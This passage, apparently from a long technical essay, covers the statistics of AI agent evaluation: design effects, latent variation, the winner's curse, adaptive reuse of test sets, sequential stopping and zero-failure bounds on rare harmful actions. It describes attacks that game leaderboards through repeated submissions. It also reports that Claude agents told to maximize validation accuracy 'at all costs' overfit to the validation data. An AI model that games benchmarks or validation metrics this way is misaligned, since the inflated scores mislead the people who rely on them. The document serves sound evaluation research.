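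An evaluator who has recorded graded scores can recalculate the results for new thresholds without rerunning the agent. But the number of configurations also multiplies across features that do require new runs. DigiWorld varies only four features, with about ten options for some of them, and has more than 3.2 million valid configurations. D'Oro and colleagues tested a sample of these.

Random sampling avoids the explosion because the number of tasks it needs does not depend on the size of the population. By Hoeffding's inequality, single runs on 738 randomly chosen tasks estimate the population average to within 5 points with 95% confidence, whether there are 3.2 million possible tasks or 5⁵⁰. This guarantee covers the average over a population the evaluator can sample from, whereas Chojecki's certificate was supposed to cover the worst case. If an agent always fails on a kind of request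 that makes up 1% of the population, its average falls by only one point, and a sample of 738 tasks would contain about seven such requests.

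## When test results depend on one another

The guarantee for 738 random tasks requires each task to be an independent draw from the population. Benchmark builders rarely choose tasks that way. They write one template and fill in different names and numbers, take dozens of issues from the same software project, or set several tasks in one simulated office. An agent that misreads the template or can't install the project's software tends to fail every task that uses it, so the tenth such task adds much less information than the first. The score is therefore less precise than it would be with the same number of independent tasks.

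### The design effect

Suppose a battery consists of groups of v tasks each, drawn independently from a larger collection of groups. Each task's result has variance σ², and two results from the same group have correlation ρ. This ρ, called the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups.

The variance of the sum of a group's v results contains σ² once for each result and ρσ² once for each of the v(v − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by v² gives the variance of the group's average, and averaging over independent groups divides that by the number of groups. For n tasks in total, the result is

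Var(score) = (σ²/n) × (1 + (v − 1)ρ).

The variance of the score is the variance that n independent tasks would give, multiplied by the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the design effect to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent tasks that would be equally precise. Intervals widen by a factor equal to the square root of the design effect. If groups differ in size, using their average size gives a reasonable approximation.

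In the running example, the standard error for the task population was 5.8 points, assuming the 50 tasks were independent draws. If the averages of two tasks in the same family have a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The standard error rises to 8.0 points, and the 50 tasks give about as much precision as 26 independent ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same formula to safety tests whose prompts come from templates. With 25 prompts per template and the same correlation, the design effect is 3.4.

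Adding tasks to the same five families soon helps very little. With 100 tasks in each family, the 500 tasks provide about as much information as 46 independent ones, and the effective sample size can never exceed 5/ρ = 50. One task from each of 50 families would give an effective sample size of 50 with a tenth as many tasks. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the corresponding ceiling of 1/ρ for a single group.

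Repeated runs of a task also form a group. In the running example, the between-task variance was 0.16 out of 0.21, so ρ = 0.76 for two runs of the same task. Five runs per task then have a design effect of about 4, which is why the 250 runs gave only about as much information as 62 single runs on different tasks. This correlation is realistic, since *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured medians of 0.74 and 0.77, depending on the prompt, for language models that attempted 99 coding problems five times each.

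The design effect depends on what the score is meant to estimate. If the five families cover all the work a company wants to automate, the choice of families adds no sampling error, and the evaluator only has to allow for the choice of tasks within them. If the families are examples of many more, the evaluator also has to allow for all the variation between families.

How much dependence reduces the effective sample size also varies with the statistic the evaluator computes. In an experiment with grouped documents, *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) found that the same 1,000 rows were worth about 217 independent observations for estimating a median and about 621 for estimating a 95th percentile. For score differences between neighboring models on MMLU-Pro, an exam with 14 subjects, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a median correlation within a subject of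 only 0.001. With about 859 questions per subject, even that gave a design effect of 1.9. The design effect was 31.5 for one pair of models whose gap came mainly from a few subjects.

### The cost of using few sources

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much precision real benchmarks lose in this way. One was GSM-Symbolic, a set of grade-school math problems in which each template produces many variants. Qiu collected a small math model's answers, then sampled 1,000 sets of 100 answered problems for each design. Every set had the same mix of difficulty levels, and the designs differed only in how many templates the problems came from.

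| Design | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals | Coverage when resampling templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 problems each | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 problems each | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 problems each | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The true spread of the scores more than tripled, but the ordinary intervals were about 13.5 points wide in every row because their formula uses only the number of problems and the spread of the results. Templates accounted for about three quarters of the variance in the model's success rate across problems, so if the model could solve one variant of a template, it could usually solve the others.

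Qiu also used the public results of 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from only 12 repositories (collections of a project's code). Tasks from the same repository are much less alike than tasks from the same template, and repositories typically explained about 3% of the variance in outcomes. Even so, taking 20 tasks from each of two repositories raised the standard deviation of a 40-task score from 7.1 points to 9.0. Those 40 tasks gave about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark.

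Taking five tasks from each of eight repositories gave slightly less variation than drawing 40 tasks at random. Only ten repositories had at least five tasks, so each sample covered most of the eligible ones, whereas a random draw might have taken too many tasks from one repository and none from another. However, giving every eligible repository the same chance of selection, whatever its size, put the average score three to four points below the full-benchmark score, a bias that extra precision doesn't remove.

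### Predicting the loss in advance

An evaluator who knew ρ before a test could calculate how many sources to include. Qiu checked whether ρ can be estimated from earlier data. For GSM-Symbolic, a pilot on templates derived from 15 of the original questions gave ρ = 0.74. With this value, the textbook formula predicts that the standard deviation with ten problems per template will be √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.77 times as large as with one problem from each of 100 templates. The ratio measured on templates from the other 85 questions was 3.52.

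The formula fell short because it assumes an unlimited number of templates. The 100-template design used a large share of those available, including 30 of the 40 at one difficulty level. When an evaluator draws t of T sources without replacement, the variance due to the choice of sources is multiplied by 1 − t/T, so it falls to zero when she uses them all. With this correction, the predicted ratio was 3.49, almost exactly right. These figures are medians over 20 ways of splitting the questions, and the errors in individual predictions ranged from −13% to +16%.

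The pilot on SWE-bench Verified needed no new testing, because earlier results were already public. Results from ten randomly chosen systems predicted the typical loss for the other 119 to within 3%, as long as the test included at least two repositories. Results from three systems predicted it nearly as well. The prediction can be less accurate for an individual system, because ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across the middle 90% of systems. With 20 tasks per repository, that gives a design effect between 1.1 and 2.4.

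The pilot's ρ can also be used to correct the error bars. Multiplying the ordinary interval's width by the square root of the textbook design effect brought coverage to 93–98% on the GSM-Symbolic designs with repeated templates, and to 94% or 95% on SWE-bench.

Evaluators more often estimate the effect of grouping from the test results themselves, for example by computing clustered standard errors, as Miller recommends, or by resampling whole groups. These methods need many groups. When Qiu resampled repositories, nominal 95% intervals covered the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one, because every resample of a single repository is identical and the interval has zero width.

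Five families is also a very small sample. If the families are random draws from a larger collection, the agent whose family averages run from 0.50 to 0.90 has a standard error of 7.1 points, calculated from the five averages, and a 95% t-interval extends 20 points either way. Hoeffding's inequality, with n = 5, gives a half-width of 61 points, which more runs or more tasks within the families would not reduce.

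The correction failed for pass@16 (at least one success in 16 attempts). The widened intervals covered the true value only 85% of the time with 20 templates and 76% with ten. The pilot's estimate of ρ ranged from 0.00 to 0.61 depending on which questions it included. Sixteen attempts at a problem give only one yes-or-no result for pass@16, so the pilot had little data to distinguish differences between templates from luck. Pilots with 24 questions raised coverage to 88% and 82%. Qiu could not rule out that the textbook factor also omits something that matters more for pass@16, and advises evaluators to mark such intervals as uncalibrated.

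A mistake in Qiu's first analysis had made these results look better. GSM-Symbolic has up to three templates for each original question, at different levels of difficulty. Qiu had split the templates between pilot and test within each level, so most of the pilot's questions reappeared in the test in another version. Splitting by original question left single-attempt results unchanged but, with ten templates, lowered pass@16 coverage from 80% to 76%.

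The design effect can predict the spread of scores well even when shared sources didn't cause it. MATH-500, a set of competition problems, has no templates, so Qiu grouped its problems by subject and difficulty. When each test used only 12 of the 35 groups, the design effect predicted the spread fairly well, but the spread arose because some tests happened to get harder groups than others. When every test had the same mix of subjects and levels, ordinary intervals reached 99% coverage without correction. Evaluators should therefore fix the mix first and then calculate ρ for whatever still varies.

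A dedicated pilot is worthwhile only if its results can be reused for many tests. The pilot for GSM-Symbolic took 2,560 model calls, compared with 1,600 for a single 100-problem evaluation.

### Causes shared by a whole test

The servers that run a test can affect every task at once, and they are easier to overlook than templates and repositories, which an evaluator can identify from the task files. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for memory and processing power. The success rate was six percentage points higher with no limits than with the recommended limits strictly enforced. On SWE-bench, raising memory to five times the baseline added 1.5 points. The engineers also noticed that scores changed with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly in heavy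 traffic, but they did not measure this.

A test run under one such setting is effectively a single group, so its results can't show how much the score would have changed under another. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (Lin, Frei and de la Peña, 2026) extends Hoeffding's and McDiarmid's inequalities to results that share an unseen cause of this kind.

Test results are exchangeable if every ordering of the same results is equally likely. If the sequence could also continue indefinitely, a theorem that Bruno de Finetti published in 1937 shows that the results behave as if they arose in two steps. First, a hidden condition θ, such as the agent's success rate under today's circumstances, is drawn at random. Then the results are drawn independently from the same distribution, which depends on θ. When θ is unknown, the results are still correlated, because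 a high θ tends to raise all of them.

For any score f calculated from the results, the error then splits into two parts:

f − E[f] = (f − E[f | θ]) + (E[f | θ] − E[f]).

The first bracket is sampling variation, the luck of the individual results once θ is fixed. The second is latent variation, the luck of getting this θ rather than another. Lin and colleagues bound the exponential of the total error, as in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality. Once θ is fixed, the results are independent, so McDiarmid's argument limits the sampling part by the same amount for every θ. For the latent part, which we can call U, they assume a number τ² such that E[e^(sU)] ≤ e^(s²τ²/2) for every s. Multiplying the two limits and choosing the best s gives their Theorem 4.2:

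Pr(|f − E[f]| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−t² / (2(C/4 + τ²))),

where C = c₁² + … + cₙ² is the sum of the squared maximum changes from McDiarmid's inequality. For an average of n results between 0 and 1, C/4 is 1/(4n), and the half-width is

ε = √(2 ln(2/δ) × (1/(4n) + τ²)).

More results shrink 1/(4n) but not τ². If τ² is zero, the formula reduces to Hoeffding's.

Lin and colleagues illustrate the theorem with 2,000 items and a success rate drawn from a Beta(50,50) distribution, which is centered on 0.50 and gives values between about 0.40 and 0.60 in 95% of draws. For a symmetric beta distribution, τ² equals the variance, here 1/404 or about 0.0025. The sampling term, 1/8,000, is about one-twentieth as large. The 95% half-width is 13.9 points, compared with 3.0 if the items were independent. It would still be 13.5 points with unlimited items.

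The design effect leads to the same conclusion. Two results that share a success rate drawn from a Beta(α, β) distribution have a correlation of 1/(α + β + 1), which is 1/101 here. The design effect for one group of 2,000 items is therefore 20.8, so the group gives about as much precision as 96 independent items. A larger group could never give more precision than 101 independent items.

An evaluator who wants the agent's average success rate over all the conditions that might have occurred needs the 13.9-point bound. If she only wants its success rate under the conditions of this test, θ is fixed and Hoeffding's 3.0-point bound is correct.

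The wider bound requires τ², which is hard to find because a single test, however long, shows the effect of only one value of θ. Without outside information, the only safe value of τ² for a score between 0 and 1 is 1/4, which gives a useless half-width of more than 100 points. An evaluator therefore has to estimate τ² from several groups or repetitions, and the bound is then no longer fully guaranteed.

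Lin and colleagues did this for MMLU, whose 14,042 questions cover 57 subjects. They treated the subjects within each of four broad domains as draws from a larger collection and fitted a beta distribution to the success rates in each domain. For six small open models, the half-width for the average subject score was 3.3 to 5.3 points, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 under the usual formula for independent questions. About 40% of extra width would have appeared even if the subjects' underlying success rates did not vary, because a concentration bound is wider than a normal approximation. The rest comes mainly from real differences between subjects. When Lin and colleagues randomly split each subject's questions in half, a model's subject scores on the two halves correlated at 0.66 to 0.95 within domains, far too high for chance.

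### Estimating a full benchmark from a subset

Sometimes the evaluator only wants to estimate the score on the full benchmark, and runs part of it to save money. Latent variation then doesn't add to the error, because a high θ raises the expected score on the subset and on the full benchmark equally.

To prove this, Lin and colleagues write the difference between the average of n items and the average of all N as a weighted sum. Each item in the subset has a weight of 1/n − 1/N, and each of the others has −1/N. The weights add up to zero. Given θ, all items have the same expected value, so the expected difference is zero whatever θ is. The squares of the weights add up to (N − n)/(nN), and Theorem 4.2 with τ² = 0 gives their Theorem 5.2. For results between 0 and 1, the half-width is

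ε = √(ln(2/δ) × (N − n) / (2nN)).

At 95% confidence, the bound is 4.1 points for 1,000 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, 1.5 points for 5,000, and zero for all of them. The bound was cautious for all six models. Even for the model whose subset scores strayed furthest, 95% of random 1,000-question subsets were within 3.0 points of the full score.

Evaluators already had nearly the same guarantee for subsets chosen at random. A bound that Robert Serfling proved in 1974 for samples drawn without replacement also gives 4.1 points here. It needs no assumption about how the results arose, because it relies only on the random choice of the subset. Theorem 5.2 mainly adds an explanation of why dependence between items, which makes the population average so hard to estimate, does not weaken the guarantee here.

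Agent benchmarks are usually too small to gain much. The half-width is 20.6 points for 40 random tasks out of SWE-bench Verified's 500, and 23.5 points for 20 of the running example's 50 tasks.

Yet savings matter most for agent tests. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median cost of $163 for running one agent on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. Ndzomga proposes keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, because tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails do little to distinguish agents. This rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks. An eighth, SciCode, had only four tasks in the range.

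The reduced sets preserved rankings much better than scores. Ndzomga used them to predict the full-benchmark results of agents whose own results had not been used to choose the tasks. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the average correlation between predicted and actual rankings was between 0.90 and 0.96 in all five kinds of check. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in actual scores in the easiest check, but only 65% for agents with unfamiliar scaffolds and 54% when a random fifth of the agents was held out. Picking the best method after seeing the results somewhat inflates all these figures, but the gap between rankings and scores is large.

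For example, suppose every agent solves 20 of 50 tasks, none solves another ten, and the remaining 20 are of middling difficulty. Agent A solves 15 of those 20 and agent B solves 12. Their full scores are 0.70 and 0.64, but on the middling tasks alone they score 0.75 and 0.60. The agents are still ranked correctly, but both scores are wrong and the gap between them is more than twice as large. Neither Serfling's bound nor Theorem 5.2 covers this error, because the evaluator picked the tasks for their difficulty. A new agent that could solve the ten hardest tasks would get no credit for them on the reduced set, and Ndzomga warns that large jumps in capability can make a selection of tasks out of date.

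Ndzomga therefore advises operators to report rankings rather than scores from reduced sets and, if they must give a score, to give a predicted full-benchmark score with a confidence interval. Ndzomga considers the method unsuitable for claims about absolute capability. A decision about whether an agent is safe or reliable enough usually depends on an absolute level, so a hand-picked subset is a poor basis for it.

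Researchers disagree about whether deliberately selecting a subset of tests estimates a score better than random sampling. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* reports that Zhang and colleagues found selection methods rarely predict stronger models' scores better than the average of a random sample, but that a more recent Bayesian method outperformed that average. A random subset at least has a valid error bound.

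### More variation than independent runs allow

*Benchmarks as Random Variables*, a 2026 workshop paper by Buran and Čadek, also found that rankings were more robust than error bars. It studied repeated runs on AIME 2025 and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. If r runs of a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the number of successes has variance rp(1 − p). Results on both benchmarks varied more than this formula predicts, which statisticians call overdispersion.

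Buran and Čadek allowed for it with a beta-binomial model, in which p itself comes from a beta distribution. The variance is then

rp(1 − p) × (1 + (r − 1)ρ), with ρ = 1/(κ + 1),

as follows from the standard formula in *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026). The second factor is again a design effect. The concentration κ measures how tightly p clusters around its expected value. With five runs and κ = 4, for example, the design effect is 1.8, and the standard deviation is 34% larger than for independent runs. This model fitted the data from both benchmarks much better. The ranking of agents hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995, but the usual methods had substantially understated the uncertainty.

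*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when ten models each searched four times for 95 known security flaws in real software. Buran and Čadek co-wrote this paper, so the confirmation is not fully independent.

Both studies predicted p from the agent's overall ability and the task's overall difficulty, so the excess variation has at least two possible explanations. Something may have linked the runs, such as a slow server that spoiled several attempts. Or an agent may be unusually good at a particular task for its general level. It would then succeed on nearly every run when the model predicted a mixture of successes and failures, which would count as excess variation even if the runs were independent. Of these two explanations, only linked runs would make the usual bounds on the battery average too narrow.

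Repeating the whole battery on different days can distinguish between these explanations, which extra runs in the same session can't do. In the running example, independent runs would give a standard deviation of 3.2 points between complete passes through the 50 tasks. If the scores on different days varied by six or seven points, something would be shifting the scores of whole sessions. Anthropic recommends running public coding benchmarks at several times and on several days, which helps to average out such shifts.

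## When the reported score was chosen after looking

A 95% bound holds when the evaluator fixes the agent, the tasks and the number of runs before seeing any results. Published scores often come instead from the best of several agents or prompts, or from a test that someone stopped when the score looked good. Selecting this way favors lucky results, so the true error probability can be far above 5% even if every run is independent.

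### The best of several agents

Suppose 20 agents attempt the same 100 tasks, and each agent has an independent 70% chance of solving each task. An agent named in advance will score 70% on average, but the best of the 20 will average about 78%. The usual 95% normal interval around the best agent's score misses the true 70% in about 44% of such tests. Hoeffding's wider interval, which extends 13.6 points either way, misses it about 2% of the time. With 1,000 such agents, however, it would miss more than half the time.

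The remedy is to require all k intervals to be correct at once. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one particular agent's score is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). By the union bound, the chance that this happens to at least one of the k agents is at most k times as large:

Pr(at least one score is off by ε or more) ≤ 2k·e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives

ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n)).

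For 20 agents on 100 tasks, the 95% half-width is 18.3 points, compared with 13.6 for a single agent. This wider margin holds for all 20 agents at once, so it holds for whichever one the evaluator picks, even if the agents' results are not independent. The half-width grows slowly with the number of agents, k, because k is inside a logarithm. For 1,000 agents it is 23.0 points, and keeping it at 13.6 points for 20 agents would take about 180 tasks. But k must include every agent tested, so a company that tries 20 versions and publishes one has k = 20.

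### When the leader is provably the best

If all the scores are within ε of the truth, an agent that leads by more than 2ε must really be the best. In this example that requires a lead of 36.6 points. Comparing agents directly lowers the requirement a little. The evaluator names the wrong agent only if some agent beats the truly best one by the required margin, so the union bound needs to cover only k − 1 comparisons, each in one direction. The difference between two agents on a task lies between −1 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a required lead of

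√(2 ln((k − 1)/δ) / n),

or 34.5 points.

Real agents mostly solve the same tasks, so the exact McNemar test, a paired test, counts only the tasks that one agent solved and the other didn't. If the agents are equally good, either one is equally likely to have solved each of these tasks. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to neighboring entries in the top thirty of SWE-bench Verified, which typically disagreed on 61 of the 500 tasks. With 61 disagreements, an entry needs a lead of 17 tasks (39 against 22), or 3.4 points, to differ significantly from one rival chosen in advance. To show that it is the best of the thirty, it would need to lead every rival by about 25 tasks, or 5 points.

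The actual leaders were tied at 396 tasks each, and the median gap between neighbors was one task. The test found no significant difference in any of the 29 neighboring pairs. On the benchmark's larger Test split, which has 2,294 tasks and a much wider range of scores, it found significant differences in 14 of 23. Entries further apart are easier to distinguish. Of all 435 pairs in the Verified top thirty, 194 differed significantly when tested individually, but only 41 did after a correction for testing so many pairs. Liu and colleagues stress that the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two agents are equally good.

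### Correcting the winner's score

A winning score tends to be too high, an effect called the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size on 14 leaderboards. For SWE-bench Verified, they drew random sets of 268 tasks from the 500, allowing repeats, and ranked all 173 entries again on each set. They measured how far each new winner's score exceeded the same entry's score on all 500 tasks, averaged the excess, and scaled it down to correct for the smaller sets. Scores on smaller sets are noisier, so nearly equal agents trade places, much as they would on a new benchmark. Full-size sets would tend to repeat gaps that arose by luck in the original scores as if they were real.

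The correction lowered the leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score on this leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those gains were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. There was not enough data to rank the 13 entries in the leading tier against each other. Corrections were larger on two benchmarks with only 50 tasks, at 3.1 points for an airline customer-service test and 3.9 for an instruction-following test.

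In simulations with known true scores, the method cut the winner's average overstatement from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical size of the error fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55, because an average correction can't account for how lucky a particular winner was. The supporting theory assumes that agents fall into groups of exactly equal ability, and Xu and colleagues warn that the method may overcorrect when real differences between agents are about as large as the noise.

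The same problem arises within a single system when developers try many prompts and report the best score. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions, using two search methods and four budgets, which gave 176 combinations. Their correction, SIREN, freezes the shortlist of prompts from the search and randomly splits a separate pool of questions in half. It uses one half to give better prompts more weight, scores the weighted mixture on the other half, and averages the results of ten such splits. It computes the confidence interval with a bootstrap that reweights the questions, and the interval's coverage is guaranteed only for large pools.

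The naive winner's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points higher than a common reference, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. SIREN gave the correct answer on whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 167 of the 176 combinations, compared with 109 for the naive score.

That comparison favors SIREN because the reference is the performance of SIREN's own weighted mixture of prompts. The weights are nearly equal, with 52.5% for a prompt that scores 0.35 and 47.5% for one that scores 0.25, so a developer who deploys only the best prompt can reasonably expect to do better than the mixture. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the average error was 0.22 points for the naive winner and 0.24 for SIREN, and both were right about tuning in 165 combinations. Most of the apparent overstatement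 therefore seems to come from the difference between deploying the best prompt and deploying the mixture.

The simplest safeguard is to choose the winner on one set of tasks and score it on another. The winner is then fixed before the second test, so the ordinary single-score bound applies.

### Tuning against the same test set

The union bound assumes that the k agents were chosen without reference to the test results. Developers who see a score, change their agent and submit it again break this assumption. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that exploits this. Suppose a test has 100 yes/no questions with hidden answers. The attacker submits 200 sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes their majority answer to each question. Each remaining set is right slightly more often than chance on these questions, and taking the majority combines these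 small advantages. The combined answers will score about 80% on the test and 50% on new questions, an error of about 30 points. For 201 submissions fixed in advance, the union bound would limit the error to 21 points.

The same thing can happen without any intent to cheat. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who predicts labels from 10,000 attributes that are pure noise. The analyst kept 500 attributes that correlated with the labels in both the training data and the holdout set (the data reserved for testing). The resulting model scored over 63% on the holdout set, although its true accuracy was 50%.

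Their solution, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst can learn from the holdout set. If a model's training and holdout scores are close, the analyst sees only the training score. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, she sees the holdout score with random noise added. In the same simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false result.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder applies a similar idea to leaderboards. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Few submissions can clear the margin, so only a limited number of feedback histories are possible. For any fixed history, the developer's next submission does not depend on the hidden data, so a union bound over all possible histories covers every submission. The error is at most of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), whereas with exact scores it can grow like √(k/n).

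*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) simplifies the feedback on each submission to one bit, which indicates whether it beat the previous best. If a developer makes at most 50 submissions, about 14 million feedback histories can lead to the seventh improvement. With 5,000 test examples, the 95% half-width is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh improvement. On a 500-task agent benchmark, the half-width for the seventh improvement would be 14.9 points.

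They also tested whether AI research agents overfit in practice. For each of eight datasets, Claude agents repeatedly trained models and checked them against the same validation data. With ordinary instructions, validation and holdout results stayed close, and one-bit feedback worked as well as exact scores. But when the agents were told to maximize validation accuracy "at all costs" and given the validation data itself, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result in 38 of 102 recorded improvements.

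The effect of ordinary tuning seems similarly mild. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 image and text classifiers and compared tuning on the test set with tuning on separate data. Test-set tuning inflated scores on every benchmark, but the inflation was often smaller than the variation from other sources of noise, and rankings barely changed when all the models were tuned the same way.

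Leaderboards that report several criteria may be more vulnerable. The Ladder works because few submissions can set a new record, but with separate scores for each task family, safety and cost, many more can be best at something. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that the test size needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches the order of √k. The paper also reports attacks on four language-model benchmarks, using up to 32,768 submissions. When the leaderboard revealed the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task, the attacker took an undeserved first place on the test in 95% of trials. When it revealed only new overall records, the attacker did so in 49%.

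None of these studies measured how much reuse has inflated the scores on a public agent leaderboard. SWE-bench's tasks and their solutions are public, so agent developers can learn from much more than the scores. The correction by Xu and colleagues covers only chance in which tasks were sampled and would not remove any bias that results from this learning.

### Stopping when the result looks good

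An evaluator can also choose among results from a single agent by deciding when to stop. Suppose she plans 250 runs but calculates a normal 95% interval after every 50, and will stop as soon as the interval excludes a rival's known success rate of 0.70. If the agent's true rate is also 0.70, each interval has about a 5% chance of wrongly excluding it, but the chance that at least one of the five does is about 14%. That chance rises to about 19% with ten equally spaced checks and about 25% with 20. If she kept adding runs and checking without limit, she would be certain to eventually get an interval that wrongly excludes 0.70.

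The union bound also works when the schedule of checks is fixed. Allowing each of five checks a 1% chance of error widens Hoeffding's half-width at 250 runs from 8.6 points to 10.3.

A confidence sequence goes further. It is a series of intervals, one after each result, that all contain the true value with 95% probability. The evaluator can therefore look after every run and stop whenever she likes. The construction starts from the proof of Hoeffding's inequality. Let Sₜ be the total error after t results, and consider

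Mₜ = e^(sSₜ − s²t/8).

By Hoeffding's lemma, Mₜ behaves like the evaluator's imaginary money in the betting intervals: it starts at 1 and never has a positive expected profit. Suppose she quits on reaching 2/δ. Her expected final money is still at most 1, so by Markov's inequality the chance that she ever reaches 2/δ is at most δ/2. This is Ville's inequality. Applying it to errors in both directions gives a half-width that holds for every t at once:

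εₜ = ln(2/δ)/(st) + s/8.

The evaluator must choose s in advance. The value that suits a planned 250 runs gives exactly Hoeffding's 8.6 points at t = 250, but wider intervals at other times, and the half-width never falls below 4.3 points. Averaging Mₜ over many values of s avoids that floor and gives

εₜ = √((t + a) ln((t + a)/(aδ²))) / (2t),

where a is a constant set in advance. The table uses a = 32, which is close to the best choice for 250 runs, and gives 95% half-widths in percentage points.

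| Results so far | Hoeffding, one planned look | Sequence with one s | Sequence averaging over s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19.2 | 25.8 | 23.8 |
| 100 | 13.6 | 15.0 | 15.6 |
| 250 | 8.6 | 8.6 | 9.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 1.7 |

The averaged version needs about a quarter more runs than a single planned look to reach a margin of error of 8.6 points, but it may let the evaluator stop early. If she only needs to know whether the agent succeeds more than half the time, she can stop after 100 runs with a score of 0.70, because the interval's lower end is 0.54.

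The betting intervals of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas have the same property, because Ville's inequality also limits the chance that the imaginary money ever reaches 20 units.

Stopping early can still distort what the test measures. If the evaluator runs easy tasks first and stops after 100 runs, her interval describes the average over only the tasks attempted so far. Choosing each task at random avoids this, as it does with the betting intervals. If she stops because the score looks good, the score will still tend to be too high, although the confidence sequence still guarantees the interval around it.

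## How many tests show that a failure is rare

An agent that deletes a customer's records once in a thousand runs can still have an excellent average score. To rule out such an agent, an evaluator needs an upper limit on the failure rate p, and often has to derive it from a test with no failures. Suppose she checks all 250 runs of the running example for harmful actions and finds none. The observed failure rate is zero, but an agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% would have a 29% chance of completing 250 runs without a failure.

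### The zero-failure bound

If the runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The evaluator can exclude every failure rate for which this chance is below the error probability δ. The highest rate that remains solves (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, which gives the zero-failure bound:

p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n).

This is the upper end of a one-sided Clopper–Pearson interval. After 250 clean runs, the 95% bound is 1.19%. For small p, the bound is close to ln(1/δ)/n. Since ln 20 is about 3, the 95% bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

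Solving for n instead gives n = ln δ / ln(1 − p), the number of runs without a failure needed to rule out a failure rate of p. The last column of the table shows how many runs the one-sided Hoeffding inequality would require.

| Failure rate to exclude | Clean runs at 95% | Clean runs at 99% | Hoeffding at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | about 1.5 million |
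| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | about 150 million |

At $2 per run, excluding a failure rate of 0.1% costs about $6,000 with the zero-failure bound and $3 million with Hoeffding's inequality. The second figure is higher because the inequality allows for a variance of up to 1/4, while a 0/1 result with a failure rate of 0.1% has a variance of only about 0.001. For n runs with failure rate p, the inequality limits the probability of a clean test to e^(−2np²), but the actual probability is about e^(−np). With 2,995 runs and p = 0.001, the limit is 99.4% and the actual probability is 5%. The exponents differ by a factor of 1/(2p), which is 500 here and grows as failures get rarer.

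### After one, two or three failures

A failure during the test doesn't end the calculation. The upper limit after k failures is the rate at which the agent would have a probability of exactly δ of failing k times or fewer. When p is small, the number of failures approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean x = np, and the limit solves

e^(−x) × (1 + x + … + xᵏ/k!) = δ.

At 95% confidence, the upper limit x on the expected number of failures is about 3.0 after no observed failures, 4.7 after one, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. Dividing x by the number of runs, n, gives the upper limit on the failure rate, so one failure in 250 runs gives a limit of 1.9%. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact limit, a quantile of the beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, where k is the number of observed failures, to decide whether to accept a control program from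 a supplier who won't reveal how it works.

Tests that allow a few failures take longer, but good agents are more likely to pass them. Passing any of the designs in the next table rules out a failure rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence. The table also shows each design's chance of passing each of two agents with lower failure rates.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Agent failing 0.05% of the time passes | Agent failing 0.01% of the time passes |
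|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 46% | 99% |

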